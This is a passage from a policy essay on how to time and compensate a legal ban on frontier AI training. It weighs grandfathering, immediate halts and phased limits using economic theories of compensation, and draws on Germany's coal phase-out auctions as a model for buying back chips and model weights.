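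Existing models meet his two conditions fairly well if they are reasonably safe. The developer has already paid to train the model, so switching it off would destroy something valuable that costs much less to keep than it did to train. If people have used the model widely without serious harm, switching it off would probably add little safety. A model that could automate AI research would fail the second condition, because removing it might prevent a great deal of harm. Scher and colleagues want to halt training before such a model exists, since governments would otherwise have to control the use of models as well as their training.

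The case for an exemption is much weaker for data centres. Their owners can use most of the chips to run existing models, which reduces the cost of complying with a ban. Although the building is durable, each training run is a new decision, and Shavell sees no reason to exempt behaviour that people can easily change, such as how often a factory checks its tanks for leaks. Most of the danger also comes from future runs. Suppose an exemption would preserve $5 billion of a data centre's value but allow training with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. The expected harm would be $10 billion, twice the value preserved.

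American power plants show how an exemption can outlast its justification. Plants built before 1970 were exempt from the Clean Air Act's standards for new plants unless their owners made major changes that increased pollution. When Shavell wrote, many of these plants were still running and produced most of the air pollution from electricity generation. He argues that the exemption should have had a time limit, because old plants become more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve.

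Exemptions that end when an owner modifies something can also discourage useful improvements. If any further training ended a model's exemption, the developer might leave a security flaw unfixed. But the developer could gradually turn the old model into a new one if the law allowed unlimited further training.

### An immediate halt

Under the strictest timetable, frontier training would stop on the day the ban became law, and developers would have to withdraw models with dangerous capabilities. The Sanders and Casar bill takes roughly this approach.

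Kaplow's argument supports this timetable if the withdrawn models are dangerous. The timetable stops harm from both existing and new models, and developers who saw the ban coming had good reason to build less. A training run finished while Congress was debating would lose most of its value if the ban passed, so developers would have little reason to rush. But if some of the models are harmless, switching them off wastes their value without improving safety. Exempting them would then be part of writing a sensible law rather than relief for developers.

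Blume and Rubinfeld's argument for compensation is strongest for engineers and small suppliers. An immediate halt without compensation is the worst of the three timetables for them, because it gives them no time to prepare. Compensation would protect them without allowing any more frontier training.

Michelman would probably expect an immediate ban to cause the most distress, because the losses would be large and sudden, and some companies would have to delete models they had spent years developing. But acting immediately may also make the government's reasons more believable. If a legislature calls frontier AI a threat to everyone's life and then allows another year of it, investors have a reason to doubt that the danger is real, and so to resent their losses more.

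### A halt on new training only

A legislature could stop frontier training at once but leave existing models in use, as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would. This would grandfather existing models but not data centres.

Kaplow's ranking puts a ban that exempts existing models above a delayed ban, because no new frontier models appear. His main concern would be the gain to companies that already own a leading model. If a ban reduced the value of a company's data centre by $5 billion and raised the value of its model by $6 billion, the company would gain $1 billion overall. Developers who expected this would have an incentive to train the largest model they could before any ban. A cut-off date would prevent a last-minute rush but not a race that had begun years before the announcement. A tax that took away the $6 billion gain would remove the incentive without switching off the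 model.

The exemption would protect many employees, because their companies would still have something to sell. But this protection would depend on what their employer owned, which has little to do with how much they needed insurance. Staff at a start-up halfway through its first large training run would get no help, while diversified shareholders in the market leader might profit.

This timetable does well on settlement costs under Michelman's test, because nobody has to calculate what a model's weights are worth. It would also cause less distress than making companies delete their models. But the start-up's founders would see the government shut down their project and protect their largest rival from competition, and they might well suspect that the rival had helped write the law.

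### Limits that tighten over a year

A slower timetable might limit training runs to 10^26 operations at first, 10^25 after six months and 10^24 after a year. Kaplow ranks this kind of relief low because it helps new projects as well as old ones. If developers could keep the models they trained during the year, they would rush to train more before each step. In the first six months, for example, they would train models just below 10^26 operations, then continue to sell them after the limit fell.

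Technical progress would also weaken the final limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If progress continued at that rate during the phase-in, a run of 10^24 operations at the end of the year would produce a model that takes about 3 × 10^24 today. To hold capabilities to the level it originally intended, the legislature would have to set the final limit at about 3.3 × 10^23.

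Blume and Rubinfeld's argument implies that notice has some value because it lets people diversify, but only while the outcome is uncertain. In the insurance example, the engineer with 100 in her employer's shares can sell them for about 70 once the market learns of the 40% risk. She can't avoid that fall in price, but selling removes her remaining risk. If she waits until the ban has passed, her shares will be worth little more than 25, even if the strictest limit is still a year away. Employees with unvested shares can't sell them.

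A year's notice would give a worker time to retrain or look for work in permitted AI while she still had an income, and would give a supplier time to look for new customers. The law could give workers this time without allowing another year of frontier training by requiring companies to keep paying them during a notice period.

Notice could also reduce the distress that concerns Michelman. People could finish their work and plan for the change, and companies that had won a delay would find it harder to claim that a majority had ignored them. But a government can also use notice as a cheap substitute for payment, as Michelman's highway official did. People who fear frontier AI would also suffer during the year, because they would have to watch companies lawfully continue work that they believed could kill their children.

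Scher and colleagues outline a staged route to their treaty for a different, political reason. The route would start with confidence-building and transparency measures and add heavier restrictions as political support grew. They also warn that waiting would let AI chips spread further and become harder to track, and that governments might build secret facilities.

A deadline for declaring chips has the same weakness on a smaller scale. During the 120 days that the draft allows for declaring large clusters, some owners might hide chips or split a cluster into smaller ones. A legislature could set the earliest deadlines for the largest clusters, which can do the most dangerous training and are hardest to hide. Small firms would then get more time, but their clusters might attract work that the larger sites could no longer do.

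### What a month of delay costs

The best timetable depends on how much harm a month of frontier training is likely to do. Suppose an immediate halt would cost investors and customers $1 trillion. Leaving existing models in use would reduce this to $600 billion, and phasing in the limits over a year as well would reduce it to $500 billion. Training during that year would do as much expected harm as six months of unrestricted training. The last three columns of the table show the total cost of each timetable, including expected harm, in billions of dollars.

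| Harm from a month of unrestricted training ($ billion) | Total harm from existing models ($ billion) | Immediate halt | Halt on new training only | Limits tightened over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 700 | 630 |
| 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 700 | 720 |
| 83 | 100 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,100 |
| 83 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,500 |

The phase-in is best only if a month of unrestricted training causes less than about $17 billion of expected harm. For a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, that threshold is equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 6,000 per month. A 10% chance of the same catastrophe, spread evenly over ten years, would mean $83 billion of expected harm a month, which makes the phase-in worse than switching everything off at once. If existing models are dangerous, as in the bottom row, the immediate halt is best.

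A rush to train during the phase-in year would weaken the case for a phase-in. If the extra training made that year as harmful as nine months of unrestricted training, the phase-in would be the best option only if unrestricted training did less than about $11 billion of harm a month.

Kaplow's preference for compensation over delay also depends on these figures. A phase-in preserves $100 billion of real value, whereas paying investors $100 billion only transfers money. If raising taxes costs the economy an extra 20 cents per dollar, the payment also adds $20 billion in costs. A halt on new training with that payment would then cost $720 billion, compared with $630 billion for the phase-in if each month of delay causes $5 billion of harm. If the monthly harm exceeds $20 billion, compensation is the cheaper way to soften the loss. Someone convinced that frontier AI is very dangerous should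 therefore agree with Kaplow's ranking, while someone who wants a ban only as a precaution may reasonably prefer a phase-in.

The risk probably varies from month to month. People who think dangerous systems are many years away will expect little harm in the next twelve months, so they will see little risk in a short phase-in. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

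The calculation should include only the harm that acting sooner would prevent. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If other countries would soon do the same training anyway, an American phase-in adds less danger than assumed in the table. Under a treaty that stopped everyone, the calculation should include all the added danger from each month of delay.

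## Whom to pay, how much and in what form

A legislature that wants to compensate some of the people who lose money from a frontier AI ban has to choose a formula for the payments. The formula determines how much taxpayers pay and, if developers know about it in advance, affects how much they build.

### Four ways to calculate a payment

The developer in the overinvestment example faces a 0.4 chance of a ban, and the best size for its data centre is $15 billion. The table shows what it would build under four formulas. As before, the expected surplus leaves out payments between the state and the developer.

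| Formula | Developer builds ($ billion) | Payment after a ban ($ billion) | Average cost to the state ($ billion) | Expected surplus ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lost value | 20 | 35 | 14 | 6.00 |
| Outlay minus resale value | 20 | 15 | 6 | 6.00 |
| Fixed sum of $15 billion | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Full cover for a fair premium | 15 | 30 | 0 | 6.75 |

Full payment and a refund of the outlay both lead the developer to ignore the ban and build what would be best if there were no ban. The refund costs the state less than half as much because it excludes lost profits.

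The fixed sum costs the state as much as the refund but causes no wasteful building, because building more does not increase it. Insurance pays more to those who build more, but their premium also rises by the expected value of the extra payout.

A cap on each company's payment can work much like a fixed sum. If the state covers the full loss up to $15 billion, this developer reaches the cap once it has built about $6 billion worth. Building more doesn't increase the payment, so the developer stops building at $15 billion. The cap has to be well below the largest developers' losses, and the law has to prevent companies from splitting up to claim more than once.

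Companies differ so much in size that a single fixed sum would suit few of them. The state could instead base each payment on what a company owned on a date that has already passed. Suppose the developer had invested $12 billion by then. A ban would reduce the value of that investment by $25.8 billion, so the state promises to pay that amount. The developer cannot change the payment now, so it expands its investment to $15 billion rather than $20 billion.

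This works only if the date comes as a surprise, since developers who expect such a formula will build early. Payment also should not depend on keeping the equipment until the ban, or companies may hold on to obsolete chips just to claim for them.

Miceli and Segerson describe two other formulas, from the economist Benjamin Hermalin, that lead landowners to invest the right amount. Under one, the state pays the owner the full amount the public gains from taking the land. Under the other, the owner may keep the land by paying the state that amount.

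If further training at a data centre would do $10 billion of expected harm and stopping would cost the owner $5 billion, a $10 billion charge for continuing would lead the owner to stop. But if officials underestimated the chance of a catastrophe by a factor of ten, they would charge only $1 billion, and the owner would pay it and continue training.

Paying the owner an amount equal to the public's gain would be worse. In Hermalin's model, landowners cannot affect how much the public gains from their land, but an AI developer can make a ban more valuable by building something more dangerous. The state would then owe the developer more.

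Paying for lost value also requires a rule for valuing the property. Many Canadian jurisdictions used to pay what a property was worth to its owner, but they switched to market value because nobody could check the owners' claims.

Even market value can be unclear. After President Kennedy's assassination, the US government took some of Lee Harvey Oswald's belongings as evidence. A court awarded his widow $3,000, the price of similar items. An appeals court raised this to more than $17,000 because the belongings' connection with the crime had made them valuable. A ban on training rival AI models could similarly make a leading model worth more. A law requiring companies to delete such models would have to specify whether compensation includes that extra value.

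### Four claimants

The table applies the three theories to four possible claimants. None of the theorists was writing about an AI ban, so the entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Claimant | Kaplow | Blume and Rubinfeld | Michelman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified shareholder in a frontier lab | Pay nothing | Pay nothing | Pay nothing |
| Lab employee with unvested shares | Pay nothing | Pay part of the loss | Probably pay |
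| Indebted data-centre owner whose chips can serve permitted AI | Pay nothing | Pay nothing, unless the loss would ruin a private owner | Probably pay nothing |
| Town that financed power lines for a cancelled site | Pay nothing | Pay part of the loss | Probably pay |

None of the three theories supports compensating diversified shareholders. They chose the investment, probably paid less for it because of the risk of a ban, and would lose only a small part of their wealth. The taxes needed to pay all their claims would do far more harm than their resentment at not being paid, even though share records would make the claims easy to calculate and so lower settlement costs.

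The theories disagree about compensating employees. By Kaplow's reasoning, employees who dislike the risk can ask for more salary and fewer shares, and a promise of compensation would give them less reason to do so. He also warns that if governments are more likely to help individuals than widely held companies, risky assets will move to individuals, who are less able to bear the risk. A lab, for example, might give its staff more shares and sell fewer to pension funds.

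Blume and Rubinfeld's argument favours the employee, who cannot sell the shares and might lose their job on the same day. Under Michelman's test, payroll records would keep the cost of settling the claim low, and the employee had little influence over the lab or the legislature. A flat payment, such as six months of a typical salary, would reduce the disagreement and protect employees from sudden hardship without rewarding them for taking more of their pay in shares.

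Debt makes the data-centre owner's loss look worse than it is. Suppose the building is worth $11 billion before the vote and $7 billion afterwards, and the owner owes $6 billion. The owner's stake falls by 80%, from $5 billion to $1 billion, although the building loses only 36% of its value. Basing compensation on that 80% fall would reward the owner for borrowing. The owner's claim is also weak under Michelman's test, because the business still has chips it can lawfully use.

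The owner may still need time to find new customers while interest falls due. A government loan at a market rate would help the owner through this period without covering the loss. *The economics of coal phaseouts* (Srivastav and Zaehringer, 2024) describes a similar approach in Chile, where companies that scrapped coal plants could get loans to build renewable energy projects.

The town's claim is the strongest under the insurance theory, except perhaps for the employee's. Suppose the town borrowed $60 million for power lines, and other customers will eventually cover $25 million of that. If the town has 5,000 residents, the remaining $35 million comes to $7,000 per resident, and the residents have no practical way to spread the risk. Officials could find most of what they would need to settle the claim in the loan documents.

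Kaplow would object that the prospect of help makes towns careless. The state could limit this by paying half the loss, and only on loans towns signed before a cut-off date.

### Taxing the winners

Makers of permitted AI and owners of exempt frontier models would profit from a ban. So would many workers whose jobs a better model might have replaced, because they would keep their wages.

Kaplow argues that the reasons for compensating losses are usually also reasons for taxing gains. For example, a ban might lower a data centre's value from $12 billion to $7 billion and raise a medical software firm's from $7 billion to $12 billion. If the ban is as likely as not, both owners face the same amount of risk. If the government removes the data centre owner's risk by paying $5 billion for the loss, it has no obvious reason not to remove the software firm owner's risk too, by taxing the $5 billion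 gain.

Ignoring gains can also lead the state to pay companies that have lost nothing overall. If a ban raised the value of a company's exempt model by $6 billion and cut the value of its data centre by $5 billion, full compensation for the data centre would raise the company's overall gain from $1 billion to $6 billion.

Kaplow does not recommend windfall taxes in general, because they discourage useful investment beforehand. Suppose a company that invests k billion dollars in medical software earns, before subtracting that investment, 3k − k²/4 billion with a ban and 1.5k − k²/4 billion without one, and the chance of a ban is again 0.4. The company invests the best amount, $2.2 billion, if it expects to keep its whole gain from the ban, $1.6 billion if it expects the state to tax away half, and $1 billion if it expects the state to take all of it. With less investment, hospitals that had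 counted on frontier models would have fewer alternatives ready after a ban.

This objection is much weaker for exempt frontier models, because a tax on their gains would discourage investment in the race that supporters of a ban want to stop.

The United States combined the two ideas when it deregulated oil prices and introduced a windfall profits tax. Officials would have trouble finding everyone who gained from an AI ban, because winners have a reason to keep quiet, unlike losers, who have a reason to show the government their accounts. A special tax on profits from a short list of models exempt from the ban would be easier to collect than a tax on every firm that gained.

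### Germany's hard-coal auctions

Germany has tested a way to pay owners for closing harmful assets without having officials value each one. Under its Coal Exit Act of 2020, owners of hard-coal plants and small lignite plants submitted sealed bids stating how much they wanted per megawatt of capacity to stop burning coal. The regulator adjusted the bids for emissions, accepted the lowest, and paid each winner what it had asked for. Srivastav and Zaehringer explain that an owner knows the cost of closing a plant better than the government does, and can exaggerate it in a negotiation. An owner who exaggerates in a competitive auction may get nothing.

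The figures below for the first six rounds, and the price cap for the last round, come from *Kosten für die Stilllegung von Kohlekraftwerken im Jahr 2021* (2023), a study for the green electricity supplier Green Planet Energy. The other results for the last round come from *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023), published by the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

| Bidding date | Price cap (€ per MW) | Capacity sought (MW) | Capacity bought (MW) | Prices paid (€ per MW) |
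|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 165,000 | 4,000 | 4,788 | 6,047–150,000 |
| January 2021 | 155,000 | 1,500 | 1,514 | 0–59,000 |
| April 2021 | 155,000 | 2,481 | 2,132 | 0–155,000 |
| October 2021 | 116,000 | 433 | 533 | 75,000–116,000 |
| March 2022 | 107,000 | 1,223 | 1,016 | 0–107,000 |
| August 2022 | 98,000 | 699 | 472 | 98,000 |
| June 2023 | 89,000 | 542 | 280 | 45,000–85,200 |

In the first round of Germany's coal phase-out tenders, competition kept the average price to €66,259 per MW, well below the cap (Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues, *Coal Phase-Out in Germany*, 2022). In April 2021, owners offered less capacity than the government wanted, so even those who bid the maximum won. The average price rose to €102,799 per MW (Bundesnetzagentur, *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process*, 2021).

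The falling caps gave owners a reason to sell early. From the fifth round, if owners offered too little capacity, the law also required the regulator to order the oldest plants to stop burning coal and pay their owners nothing. The March 2022 round also attracted too few bids, yet the average price was only about €45,000, according to Enerdata. The threat of uncompensated orders may have kept the price low, but two plants made up nearly all the capacity in that round, so their owners' circumstances could also explain it.

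The regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, carried out the threat. When the final round fell 262 MW short, it announced a ban on coal burning at a plant of nearly 780 MW, with thirty months' notice and no payment. Over the seven rounds, it bought out 41 facilities with about 10.7 GW of capacity and imposed unpaid bans on three others with 1.4 GW. From 2027, it will order all remaining closures of this kind without compensation.

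Two companies dominated the lignite industry, leaving too few competitors for an auction of the large plants, so the government negotiated payments of €4.35 billion. Green Planet Energy estimates that, per unit of capacity, this was 3.5 to 4 times what the auctions cost. Weak bargaining explains only some of the difference, because the payments also covered mine restoration and lignite plants may have been more profitable.

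The auctions also had faults. Winners in the opening round had to stop selling coal power after about a month, which suited owners who were planning to close anyway. Scott and colleagues suspect that the hope of payment also kept some loss-making plants open. The fixed costs of keeping a plant running were roughly €30,000 to €50,000 per MW a year, and a successful bid could pay several times that.

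The adjustment for emissions also favoured bids from modern plants. The regulator divided each bid by the plant's yearly emissions per MW of capacity, which were higher for modern plants because they ran for more hours. Plants that had opened in 2014 and 2015 made up about half the capacity bought in the first round, while older plants that emitted more for each unit of electricity stayed open and ran more often.

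Plant owners received a small part of the money Germany set aside for leaving coal, about €5 billion through the lignite deal and the auctions. The government committed about €40 billion to coal regions until 2038 and up to €5 billion to workers until 2048. Blume and Rubinfeld's argument would support giving priority to workers and towns, though much of the regional money was for new infrastructure and research institutions.

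### What an AI auction would need

A frontier ban could stop dangerous training at once, so an AI auction could pay owners to retire chips that someone might otherwise use for secret training, rather than pay companies to stop training. In Germany's coal auctions, owners who waited for a later round kept burning coal. The training ban would have to apply to everyone from the first day so that AI companies could not keep training while they waited for a better price.

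The auction would also need many competing sellers. Only a few companies own frontier models, and if the government wants every model, the owners have no reason to compete on price. An auction would work better for chips because many smaller firms own clusters. But a cloud company that owned half the chips the government wanted could safely bid the maximum. The government might auction the smaller clusters and set the price of the largest owners' chips by law.

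If officials paid the same for every chip, owners would hand in their oldest ones. Officials could instead pay for computing power, with a higher rate for chips that work well together in large training runs. A preference for modern equipment was a fault in the coal auctions, but it would make sense for chips.

Srivastav and Zaehringer doubt that payments would attract new coal plants, because a new plant loses more by closing and would have to bid high. Germany also banned new coal plants. An auction for chips would be easier to exploit, since a speculator could buy used chips cheaply after a ban and offer them to the government the next day. The auction should therefore accept only chips that bidders owned before a cut-off date.

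Retiring some chips would make the remaining ones more valuable, just as closing coal plants raised the profits of those that stayed open. Lower price caps in later rounds, or a credible threat of closure without compensation, would discourage owners from waiting for their chips to gain value. A levy on the remaining owners could also fund the closures, as suggested in the coal debate. For AI, this would tax part of their gain from having fewer competitors.

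Finally, a government should decide whether it may want the capacity back. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany let twelve retired plants, with about 40% of the capacity it had bought, return to the market temporarily. A government could store surrendered chips in case a pause ended, but they age so quickly that they might be worth little by then.

### Paying for chips and weights

Neither of the two detailed proposals for a ban includes compensation for investors' main losses. But Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding countries for joining their treaty by giving them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, which is a kind of compensation to governments.

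A government could pay owners on condition that they surrender their chips. A firm with 32 H100s has about $1 million of hardware at 2025 prices. If a ban made the chips nearly worthless to the firm, it might hide them or sell them secretly. An offer of $1 million would make that pointless unless an illegal buyer would pay more. The offer would also help officials find chips they did not know about.

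Model weights are harder to buy because they are files, so a company could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another. Paying in instalments would give the company a reason not to keep a copy. Germany planned to pay its lignite companies in equal instalments over fifteen years.

Suppose a company is due $6 billion for deleting a model, in fifteen yearly payments of $400 million, and loses all future payments if anyone finds a copy. If a company that keeps a copy has a 30% chance of being caught right after the first payment, when $5.6 billion is still due, its expected loss is about $1.7 billion. It would keep a copy only if the copy was worth more than that. A founder who believed the model could lead to superintelligence might think it was, so the government would still need inspections and criminal penalties.

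As in an auction, only chips owned before a cut-off date should qualify. Payment conditional on surrendering chips or weights does not help employees, contractors and towns, because they have none to surrender.

### Insurance that developers fund in advance

Compulsory insurance could cover these people, with developers paying the premiums before any ban. When people underestimate a risk, Kaplow prefers such insurance to compensation after the event.

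A fund that covered all the developers' losses would run short of money, because a ban would hit every developer at once. Even if the fund had collected every premium, it would have $12 billion to meet a $30 billion claim from each developer like the one in the example. The treasury would have to make up the difference, and in return it could keep the $12 billion if no ban passed.

A fund for workers and towns would be much cheaper. Suppose they would lose $100 million in a ban for every $1 billion of construction. If the chance of a ban is 0.4, a fair premium is $40 million per $1 billion. A developer that had to pay it would reduce construction from $15 billion to $14.3 billion, the best amount once these losses are counted. After a ban, the fund would owe $1.4 billion and would have collected about $0.6 billion, so taxpayers would add less than $1 billion. The premium would be too high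 if workers already earned higher wages for taking the risk, because the developer would then pay for that risk twice.

Such a fund costs money to run even if no ban ever passes. Kaplow accepts that this is a reason to compensate losses from unlikely reforms after they happen, but he notes that agreeing on a formula in advance can prevent expensive disputes.

The fund should not pay people only for losses they failed to insure against or avoid. Kaplow points out that if the state covers half of any uninsured loss, someone who buys a dollar of insurance pays the full premium but gives up 50 cents of compensation from the state. Similarly, if the fund covered part of the fall in the value of employees' shares, an engineer would have less reason to sell her vested shares and buy something safer. If the fund instead paid each employee a flat amount, she would receive the same payment whether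 or not she sold them.
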